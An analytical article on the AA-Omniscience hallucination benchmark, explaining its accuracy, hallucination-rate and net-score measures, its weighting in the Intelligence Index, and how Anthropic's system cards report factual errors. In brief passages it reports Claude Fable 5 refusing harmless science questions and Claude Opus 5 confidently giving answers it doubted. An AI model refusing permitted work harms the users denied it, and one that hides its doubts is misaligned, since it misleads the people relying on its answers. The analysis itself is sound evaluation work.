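With c correct answers and i incorrect ones out of N questions, the three published measures are

accuracy = c ÷ N

hallucination rate = i ÷ (N − c)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ N.

The denominator of the hallucination rate, N − c, is every question that the model didn't get right, whether its response was wrong, partially correct or an abstention. Multiplying the rate by that share of the questions gives the error rate:

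error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

The index is accuracy minus the error rate, in points. At launch, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore gave wrong answers to 0.61 × 0.81, or about 49%, of the questions, and its index was about −10. Grok 4's accuracy also rounded to 39%, but its hallucination rate was 64%, so it was wrong on about 39% of the questions and scored about 0.

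The table adds two Claude models from the launch and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released two days later. Gemini's figures are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page as of March 2026. The error rates and the shares of answers that were wrong are calculated from the published figures and ignore partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Wrong share of answers given | Index |
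|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | about −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 56% | 91% | 40% | 42% | 16 |

### What a hallucination rate of 91% means

Gemini 3 Pro's 91% is the share of questions it answered wrongly, rather than abstaining, among the 44% that it failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 40% of all questions, and 42% of the answers it gave were wrong, the lowest share in the table.

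Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It had the lowest hallucination rate at launch because it usually declined when it didn't have the right answer, but well over half of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs attempted accuracy, and on these questions an answer from Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to be correct. The hallucination rate is useful for predicting whether a model will decline when it doesn't have the right answer.

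The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. In the March 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis, raising GPT-5's reasoning setting from low to high increased its accuracy from 37.4% to 40.7% and its index score by about two points. Its error rate rose only from 47.5% to 48.7%, but its hallucination rate rose from 76% to 82%. At the high setting, GPT-5 abstained or gave a partial answer less often, and most of the additional full answers were right. The hallucination rate's denominator excludes right answers, so it shrank, and wrong answers made up a larger share of it.

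### How the order changed at launch

Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), ranks Grok 4 first on accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top three on the index are Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude models have the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude Opus 4.1 gained the most from the penalty, because it gave about three fewer right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5 but 18 fewer wrong ones.

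Jackson and colleagues divide the models into four groups by accuracy and index. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 rank high on both. GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting and Gemini 2.5 Flash are among the ten most accurate models but score poorly on the index because they often guess. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are less accurate but abstain more, a combination the team calls lower knowledge with higher reliability. The remaining models have low accuracy and guess rather than abstain.

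Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Claude Haiku 4.5 may suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up. That is plausible, but the benchmark gives models no tools, so it doesn't test this. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more wrong answers than right ones, and it is in the "higher reliability" group only because models with similar accuracy did much worse. The researchers also warn that the groups may not carry over to questions of a different difficulty.

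General capability was a poor guide to the index. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did well on the company's composite of ten other benchmarks but badly on AA-Omniscience. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that most rankings placed well behind the leaders, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Among models with published sizes, larger ones answered more questions correctly but were not consistently more likely to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer, as one would expect if caution depends largely on training and much less on size. Models that cost more to run tended to have a higher index, though Claude Haiku 4.5 beat GPT-5 (high) at a much lower cost.

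No model led in all six domains. Claude Opus 4.1 was first in law, in software engineering, and in the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was first in business, and Grok 4 was first in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues conclude that users should choose a model for their own field. Large differences between domains support this advice. For example, Grok 4 Fast was seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but 16th overall. Small leads are weaker evidence because a domain averages only about 1,000 questions, so a gap of two or three points could be chance.

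### A model that never answers

A model that declined all 6,000 questions would score 0 and rank fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues list this as a limitation, but it also restates their main result, that all but the top three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, those 33 models would have done better to decline every question. However, the ranking is not much help in choosing a model, because it would place one that never answers above GPT-5.

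Jackson and colleagues reply that the problem hardly arises in practice. In their tests, the model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

That reply held for about six months. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reported a score of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from a Chinese laboratory. It has one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas Grok 4 has three trillion, according to Elon Musk. MiniCPM5-1B declined to answer the vast majority of the questions. Three other models of about the same size guessed far more often and scored between −83 and −89. MiniCPM5-1B also did better than GPT-5 (high), which scored −10 at launch.

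By September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, followed by a model at 12%. MiniCPM5-1B's index was below zero, so most of the answers it gave were wrong. Together, its hallucination rate and index imply that it answered few questions and got at most about 1% of all questions right.

A user on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page took the 1% at face value, asking why the model was beating the leading systems and calling it almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. The developers replied that small models can achieve such a figure by frequently refusing to answer, and that it has to be read together with the answer rate and accuracy. They had left it out of their own list of results for that reason.

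Artificial Analysis defended the score, calling abstention "the more honest posture". This is right for a model that knows almost none of the answers, and the other models' scores of −83 to −89 are a fair measure of how much they made up. But the low hallucination rate doesn't show that MiniCPM5-1B can tell what it knows from what it doesn't, because a program that printed "I don't know" every time would have a rate of 0%. A related model with two billion parameters attempted 29% of the questions, with an accuracy of 8% and a hallucination rate of 22% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About seven in ten of its answers were wrong, and it scored −12, which ranked it below MiniCPM5-1B even though it knew more.

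The prompt is public, so a developer could raise a model's negative index by making it decline every question in that format. The model's accuracy would drop to zero, though, so anyone who looked at both figures would notice.

### Why one point?

Jackson and colleagues took their formula from the SimpleQA paper, which proposed subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer without specifying its size. They set the penalty equal to the reward for a right answer. They suggest halving it as a possible revision, so that a model with 50% right and 50% wrong would score 25, while one that abstained on every question would still score 0.

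The published accuracy and hallucination rate are enough to calculate the score at any penalty L:

score = accuracy − L × (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 21 | 5 | −56 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 5 | −6 | −50 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

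Halving the penalty would put all four models above one that never answers, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 would score almost the same. But gpt-oss-120b (high), which had an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 91% in March 2026, would still score about −14.

A higher penalty would suit much of the subject matter better. A penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile to answer a medical or legal question at 51% confidence, and Jackson and colleagues chose their domains partly because the work requires factual precision. But a lower penalty would produce a more sensible-looking ranking. At a penalty of 3, which requires 75% confidence, Claude Haiku 4.5 overtakes Claude Opus 4.1, and both score far below zero. Readers can apply their own penalty to the published figures, so Artificial Analysis has little reason to lower the one it uses.

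### Hard questions and a changing grader

Whether a model scores above zero depends on how hard the questions are, so zero isn't a natural dividing line between reliable and unreliable models. The agent selected questions that existing models find difficult, and with easier ones every model would get more right and fewer wrong. The launch announcement's claim that all but three models are more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly is explicitly limited to difficult questions like these.

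A revision in October 2026 had the opposite effect. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed. On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Artificial Analysis attributes this to the change in questions and also calls the index the "Net Score". The best model now scores 54, even on the harder set.

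The company keeps most of the questions private because developers might train on the public ones. It can then compare models' scores on the two sets. At the launch of version 1.1, the scores of 86 models on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. This shows that the public questions are a representative sample. It can't yet show whether developers have trained on them, but a gap that appeared later would be a warning sign.

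Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 may word the questions in a way that favors OpenAI's models, and they propose using several models to write questions in future. The launch results don't suggest a large advantage, since GPT-5 (high) only matched Grok 4 on accuracy and scored well below zero. The researchers also note that all the questions are in English and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

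The grader also adds uncertainty. If it marks a right answer as wrong, the model loses two points on the index, compared with one on accuracy. Artificial Analysis has replaced the grader twice, first with Gemini 3 Flash when Google withdrew the original and then, in August 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The August update also changed the graders of other benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores rose slightly and overall rankings stayed largely the same.

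Small gaps between models' index scores are less reliable. Between the benchmark's launch and March 2026, Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41% while its hallucination rate stayed at 64%. This raised its index from about 0 to about 4, a change nearly as large as Claude Opus 4.1's lead over it at launch. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the change, though a new grader could account for it.

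## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: an error measure inside a general ranking

AA-Omniscience is also one of nine benchmarks that Artificial Analysis combines into the Intelligence Index, a more widely quoted score for general capability. In the current version, a model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the Index and its non-hallucination rate, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. In late October 2026, that 5% determined which model ranked first. A flaw in the weights is that one more right answer can lower the score of a model that is very accurate but rarely abstains.

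### How the weights grew

Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to the Index with version 4.0 in January 2026, two months after launching the benchmark. The same update removed MMLU-Pro. That test rewards guessing, but the technology news site VentureBeat reported that it was removed because leading models scored so well on the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished between them. Top scores on the Index fell from 73 to 50 or below under the new version.

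| Index version | Date | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 8% | 4% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 | September 2026 | 10% | 5% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 10% | 5% |

Version 4.2 also dropped GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA that Artificial Analysis (2026) described as saturated. Two of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey have now left the Index, and a third, Humanity's Last Exam, remains in a revised form called HLE-Diamond. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10% and gives zero points for "I don't know". The other seven benchmarks give points for completed tasks or solved problems. Only the 5% component gives a model credit for abstaining.

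Artificial Analysis measures caution in its main ranking and in other indexes. Its index for finance work gives 5% of its weight to the non-hallucination rate, to avoid fabricated figures or citations. Its Decision Index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. Epoch AI, by contrast, told models to guess for its own capability index.

### What the weights reward

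Accuracy and the non-hallucination rate enter the Index as plain proportions. The methodology page describes a conversion for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work whose ratings work like chess ratings, but none for these two. With accuracy A and hallucination rate H as fractions, a model therefore collects

10A + 5(1 − H)

of the 15 available points. A model that abstains on everything has A = 0 and H = 0, so it gets 5 points. One that answers everything has H = 1 and gets 10A, so it needs 50% accuracy to match the model that never answers. The invented models A and B from the first section would get 6.0 and 8.1 points, which puts the more cautious B ahead.

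To see when a guess pays, suppose a model replaces one abstention out of N questions with an answer that has probability p of being right. Accuracy rises by p/N on average, which is worth 10p/N points. The hallucination rate changes in two ways. A wrong answer adds to its numerator, and a right answer shrinks its denominator. For large N, the average increase in H is

(1 − p(1 − H)) ÷ (N(1 − A)),

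and each unit of H costs 5 points. The guess raises the score when the gain exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

p > 1 ÷ (2(1 − A) + 1 − H).

When A and H are both 0.5, the threshold is 0.67, which is equivalent to a penalty of 2 points for each wrong answer. The net score's threshold is always 0.5. The next table applies the formula to results from late 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Guess when confidence exceeds | Equivalent error penalty L |
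|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on everything | 0% | 0% | 33% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 84% | about 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | Never | – |

The threshold is lowest for models that answer little and highest for accurate models that seldom abstain. This is mostly sensible, since a model with many errors should be more reluctant to add another, but the threshold should not be so high that even a correct new answer lowers the score. This happens with Claude Fable 5.1. Per 100 questions, it gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and the other 10 are abstentions or partial answers. Its score is 6.8 + 5 × 10/32, or 8.36. If it answered one more of those 10 correctly, accuracy would add 0.1 points, but the drop in the non-hallucination rate from 10/32 to 9/31 would subtract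 0.11, leaving 8.35.

The loss is tiny, and because the published figures are rounded, this model may not have quite reached the point where it begins, H = 2(1 − A). But the score moves in the wrong direction, and more accurate models will have this problem at lower hallucination rates. Replacing the hallucination rate with the error rate would ensure that a right answer never lowers a model's score. With the present weights, the threshold would then be a constant 33%. Splitting the 15 points equally between accuracy and the absence of errors would raise it to 50% and reproduce the ranking by net score.

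### The order in late 2026

Version 5.0 of the Index uses the revised AA-Omniscience, version 1.1. The table combines results from the benchmark's leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The points out of 15, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5, the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1 and the overall score of GPT-6.2 Astra are calculated from the published figures.

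| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Points out of 15 | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Highest | – | – | – | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | Second | 59% | – | – | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 54 | 10.3 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 48 | 9.0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 46 | 8.4 | 55 or lower |
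| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 46 | 9.6 | 50 |

(The overall scores in the last two rows date from October and the others from November, after a small regrading of one physics benchmark.)

Among the four models with complete figures, Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate and Gemini 4 Argon the least, 20 points behind. Their net scores are equal because Argon gives about 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. The Index formula gives Argon more points than either Claude model, although Claude Opus 5.5 has a higher net score than Argon. Argon still comes last overall because it is weaker on other benchmarks, so a good result on AA-Omniscience does little to raise a model's overall rank.

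The error measure can still decide the order of models with close scores. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on October 28, it had 59 points and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. If accuracy had determined all 15 points, Carbon would have lost about 1.6 points and Claude would have gained about 0.8. Claude would then have stayed first, because that combined change of more than two points is larger than any lead Carbon could have had before rounding.

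A substantial rise in the hallucination rate hardly lowers a model's Index score. The rate went from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Taken alone, that increase lowers the score by 0.45 points, while the model's overall score rose by 5. Artificial Analysis lists knowledge among the new model's strengths because of its accuracy, and gives the hallucination rate in a chart caption. With a hallucination rate of 59%, GPT-6.2 Astra would need an accuracy of about 71% to match Carbon's net score of 54.

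A reader can't tell any of this from the total alone, and a breakdown by category doesn't help much. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, shows the Artificial Analysis total beside a profile of the four categories. But the category that contains AA-Omniscience also contains HLE-Diamond, so its score combines accuracy, caution and exam performance.

### The first strong scores at high penalties

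The two Gemini 4 models' results clearly differ from those in earlier sections, where the leading models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. These scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 13 | −91 |
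| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 2 | −130 |

All four models score higher than they would by abstaining on every question when the penalty is 3, and both Gemini models still do when it is 9, where the threshold is 90%. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers and about 96% of Argon's were right. The figure for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the five models compared in the previous section, was 58%.

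Argon overtakes Carbon when the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 4. Below that, Carbon's ten extra right answers per 100 questions outweigh its two or three extra wrong ones. Argon may be the better choice for someone looking up drug interactions, though it would decline to answer about half of questions as hard as these. Neither model was available to the general public when Artificial Analysis published these results.

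### Two routes to fewer wrong answers

Between 2025 and 2026, Google's models reduced their wrong answers mostly by abstaining more, and OpenAI's by learning the right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives results on the original question set, so they can be compared with those of older models. The figures are rounded and given per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
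|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high), 2025 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high), 2026 | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 41 | 49 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max), 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 |

Argon gave 32 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and 6 fewer right ones, so more knowledge can't explain the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released between the two, had an accuracy of 55%, so the drop in accuracy came with Argon. The tradeoff was still a good one, because Argon scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 times the credit for a right one.

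GPT-6 Astra gave 30 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 and 22 more right ones. Its abstentions and partial answers rose by only about 7, so most of the drop in wrong answers was matched by a rise in right ones. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had similar net scores on this question set, 42 and 43, which hides the fact that Argon leaves four questions in ten without a full answer, while GPT-6 Astra gets nearly two in ten wrong.

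The hallucination rate is a poor guide to this kind of progress, as Anthropic's models show. The rate barely changed between Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 (48%) and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026 (50%), but accuracy rose from 36% to about 65%, and the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to about 17%. The two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, but the newer version was slightly harder for most models, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

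In Google's next step, from Argon to Carbon, both measured on version 1.1, right answers rose from 48 to 58 per 100 questions and wrong answers from about 2 to between 4 and 5. About four in five of the additional answers were right. Carbon may store more facts than Argon, or it may give answers that Argon would have withheld. Running both models with an instruction to guess, as Epoch AI does, would help distinguish these explanations.

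Comparisons across versions of the benchmark need more care than the average change suggests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that net scores were 2 points lower on version 1.1 on average, with a median difference of 0.6. Argon's score rose by 4 points and its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate only fell from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis doesn't give a cause, but corrected questions could account for part of Argon's improvement. If a model almost never guesses, many of its recorded errors may be right answers that the old answer key marked wrong. The fall from 15% to 4% therefore probably doesn't reflect a change in the model's behavior.

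The overall Index is even less suitable for tracking a trend. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model a score of 61 in early September. Its score was 53 at the end of that month and 57 in late October, and the benchmarks and weights had changed each time.

### Did the ranking change the models?

Google's models began abstaining more after AA-Omniscience joined the Index, and the change raised Google's scores. The timing suggests that a prominent ranking can make developers reduce guessing, but it fits other explanations equally well. Google may have responded to complaints from users, or to customers whose software agents act on whatever the model tells them. It may also have changed its training for some unrelated reason. Test results can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only what the model did.

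Artificial Analysis credits Argon's gain on the Index partly to fewer hallucinations. Argon scored 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview under the version then in use. The fall in hallucination rate to 15% added at most 4.25 of those points, even assuming the older model's rate was 100%, and Argon's lower accuracy subtracted half a point. Nearly all of the rest must have come from other benchmarks. A developer could have gained more from improving at coding and office work, but 4 points still matter when the top three models are 3 points apart, as they were when version 5.0 launched.

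OpenAI faced the same weights, but its models moved in the opposite direction between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, at least on the hallucination rate. Any influence the 5% component had on developers was not enough to prevent this.

It is also unclear whether Gemini 4 is as cautious outside this test. The AA-Omniscience prompt encourages abstention, though Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained. Argon may be more cautious in general, or it may be better at following the instruction. If it is only better at following the instruction, users who ask a question without it could see many more wrong answers than a hallucination rate of 4% suggests.

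## Anthropic's system cards and the net score

Artificial Analysis can calculate a net score for any model it tests, but developers choose whether to report wrong answers in their own documents. Anthropic does so in many of its system cards, the technical reports it publishes with new models. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 listed right, wrong and "unsure" answers without combining them. In February 2026 Anthropic made the net score "a primary metric" in the card for Claude Opus 4.6, and it still presented that score first in September. In two of the 2026 cards, a newer model or a higher reasoning setting gave more right answers but had a lower net score. The cards are useful for comparing Claude models, but their scores can be well above those outside testers measure.

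### How the reporting changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 covers three tests: 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult, human-written questions; SimpleQA Verified; and AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis had launched about a week earlier. Anthropic says the ideal model maximizes right answers and minimizes wrong ones, but doesn't specify how many right answers make up for a wrong one. On SimpleQA Verified, Opus 4.5 gave more right answers than earlier Claude models but also tended to give more wrong ones, and without a set penalty for wrong answers, a reader can't tell whether that is an improvement.

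Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calculates a net score by subtracting wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic reasons that an honest model should recognize when it doesn't know something, and the net score rewards abstaining over guessing. The charts show the share of right answers beside the net score. Subtracting the net score from the share of right answers gives the share of wrong answers, and the remainder is abstentions.

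| Card | Factual tests | Results shown | Role of the net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience | Right, wrong, unsure | None |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same three, and part of ECLeKTic | Right answers, net score | "A primary metric" |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | None in the contents | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | The same three, and all of ECLeKTic | Right, wrong, unsure | In every chart caption |
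| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Public questions of AA-Omniscience | Net score, then right, wrong, abstained | First chart and executive summary |

The gap in the middle of the table is for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model list no section on honesty or factual questions. Anthropic says it tested Sonnet 4.6 in somewhat less detail than Opus 4.6 because Sonnet 4.6 wasn't a frontier model. Some of the missing results appeared later in the card for Mythos Preview, which included Sonnet 4.6 as a comparison.

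ECLeKTic, the fourth test, is a Google dataset of questions in 12 languages. Google took each question from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages at the time, then translated the question into the other 11. A model that learned a fact from a Hindi article therefore has to retrieve it when the question is in Portuguese. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 only on the questions in their original language but tested Mythos Preview on the whole set, which is harder, so the scores in the two cards aren't comparable.

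### Mythos Preview's results

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to the Mythos Preview card, gives figures from the bar charts. It reports that on 100Q-Hard the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%. The remaining 27.0% were wrong, so the net score, correct minus wrong, is 33.1. The same arithmetic gives the other entries in this table that aren't in the guide.

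| Mythos Preview | Right | Unsure | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 12.9% | 27.0% | 33.1 |
| ECLeKTic, all languages | 32.7% | 55.2% | 12.1% | 20.6 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 70.2% | – | at most 29.8% | at least 40.4 |
| AA-Omniscience | 70.8% | – | at most 29.2% | at least 41.6 |

Of the questions it didn't get right, Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to about two thirds on 100Q-Hard and fewer than one in five on ECLeKTic, and abstained on the rest. It may abstain more reliably when a subject is wholly unfamiliar than when it has partly learned the fact. Its net score is still higher on 100Q-Hard because it answered a larger share of questions correctly there. When it answered, it was right 69% of the time on 100Q-Hard and 73% on ECLeKTic. With a penalty of 3, it would need to be right 75% of the time to break even, so it would have scored higher on either test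 by abstaining on every question.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview's high net scores indicate "better calibration than previous models", and it drew the same conclusion about Opus 4.6, but high net scores don't establish this. A model that answered every 100Q-Hard question and got about two thirds of them right would also have a net score of 33. Mythos Preview gave about 19 more right answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.6, which got 41% right. Those extra answers would raise the net score by about 19 points if they all replaced abstentions, or about 38 if they all replaced wrong answers, so greater knowledge could account for most or all of the improvement. To show better calibration, Anthropic would have to compare the models' confidence with how often they were right.

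Sonnet 4.6 got 39.2% of the 100Q-Hard questions right, which puts it third on accuracy, after Mythos Preview in first and Opus 4.6 in second. Mythos Preview also has the highest net score. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are so close on accuracy that Sonnet 4.6 would overtake Opus 4.6 on net score if it gave two fewer wrong answers per 100 questions.

A difference that small would mean little on this test. The name 100Q-Hard suggests a set of 100 questions. A single run through 100 questions can't produce a score of 60.1%, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. Averaging evens out the variation between runs but doesn't make the set any larger. If Mythos Preview's net score is meant to predict results on similar questions, its margin of error with 100 questions could be as large as 17 points. Comparisons between models are more precise because every model gets the same questions.

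### When more reasoning lowers the score

Claude models can reply immediately or reason first, a mode Anthropic calls extended thinking. A separate effort setting controls how much work goes into a response. Extended thinking and higher effort both tend to produce more right answers, and can also make a model abstain less.

The net score has a threshold of 50%, so it rises only if right answers increase by more than half the drop in abstentions. On AA-Omniscience, extended thinking raised Opus 4.5's share of right answers by 8.2 points and reduced its "unsure" responses. Wrong answers would have increased only if abstentions had dropped by more than 8.2 points, and the net score would have fallen only if that drop had exceeded 16.4 points. Abstentions also fell on SimpleQA Verified but not on 100Q-Hard, so Anthropic found no general effect of thinking on how often the model declined to answer.

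For Opus 4.6, extended thinking consistently helped on the three English tests, but raising the effort setting as well didn't. Higher effort produced more right answers and what Anthropic calls a "commensurate" increase in wrong ones. The net score fell, so wrong answers must have increased by more than right ones. Abstentions must have fallen too, since both right and wrong answers increased. On ECLeKTic, higher effort also gave Opus 4.6 its best share of right answers but a slightly lower net score than thinking alone.

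This is the clearest case in the cards of extra reasoning turning abstentions into wrong answers. The effect isn't general, since a higher reasoning setting raised GPT-5's net score on AA-Omniscience. The extra reasoning may have led Opus 4.6 to accept answers for which it had little evidence. Opus 4.6 may also have treated a request for more effort as a request for an answer. Anthropic doesn't test either explanation.

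Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose the higher effort setting and pay for the extra computation, while someone who looked at the net score would not. Because the two increases were similar in size, the break-even penalty is probably not far below 1, so a user who considers wrong answers only mildly harmful could still reasonably choose the higher setting.

### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

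Anthropic (2026) released one model in two forms in June. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that pass some requests on risky subjects to an older model. Claude Mythos 5 is available to selected partners without the relevant safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports factuality results for Mythos 5.1.

Its net score on the public AA-Omniscience questions was 0.57, or 57 on the scale that Artificial Analysis uses. The same score could come from 57% right and none wrong, or from 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong, so the second chart is useful because it shows the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, though the difference was within the error bars, and higher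 than those of all other Claude models.

Mythos 5.1 was more accurate than its predecessor, but the executive summary states that it also gave more incorrect answers. Reporting only accuracy would have made it look like a plain improvement. The drop in net score is too small to show that Mythos 5.1 is worse on this measure, but the rise in accuracy without a rise in net score suggests that it gained right answers mostly by answering more questions.

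The next table lists the reversals that Anthropic describes, together with one from Artificial Analysis' October results.

| Comparison | Test | More right answers | Higher net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with thinking, at two effort settings | The three English tests | Higher effort | Thinking alone |
| Opus 4.6 with thinking, at two effort settings | ECLeKTic, original languages | Higher effort | Thinking alone, slightly |
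| Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 | AA-Omniscience, public questions | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5, within error bars |
| Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |

In all four comparisons, the model or setting that answers more questions has higher accuracy but a lower net score. The margins are mostly small, so a modest change in the penalty could make the net score ranking match the accuracy ranking in most cases.

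### Confident answers in Opus 5

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Opus 5 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The net score can't detect this. It subtracts one point for a wrong answer whether the model was sincerely mistaken or had reason to doubt the answer and didn't mention it, and it adds a point if the doubtful answer happens to be right. A mistaken model needs better information, while a model that doesn't mention its doubts could improve by acting on what it already has, as Wang and colleagues showed when they applied a threshold to models' stated confidence.

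*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucinations than Fable 5, but otherwise presents Opus 5 as addressing many complaints about Fable 5, including its high price and its refusals of harmless science questions. So a newer Claude model isn't always more cautious, and a customer who moved to Opus 5 for those reasons may now get more false statements.

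### Comparing the cards with outside tests

Anthropic's scores are much higher than those from Artificial Analysis. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 40 on AA-Omniscience. In Anthropic's September chart, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, scored slightly more than 57. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 a score of 46 and Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 57, although Artificial Analysis had by then moved to a slightly harder set of questions.

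The safeguards probably account for part of the gap. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with its fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 switched on, and the fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index. Most of those tasks were scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. Chance could account for several more points, since Anthropic used only the public questions. Artificial Analysis had published 600, which gives a score of 57 a margin of error of about six points.

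The two organizations may also have used different prompts, effort settings or graders. The public questions may have been in the training data too, since Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, months after Artificial Analysis published them. There is no direct evidence of this, but the possibility is a good reason to prefer scores from private questions when comparing Claude with other companies' models.

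Because 100Q-Hard is private, its questions are less likely to leak into training data than public ones, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the answers or rerun the test. Moving from 100Q-Hard to public questions made the September result easier to reproduce. The move also left only one factual test, in English, compared with four tests in 12 languages in the Mythos Preview card.

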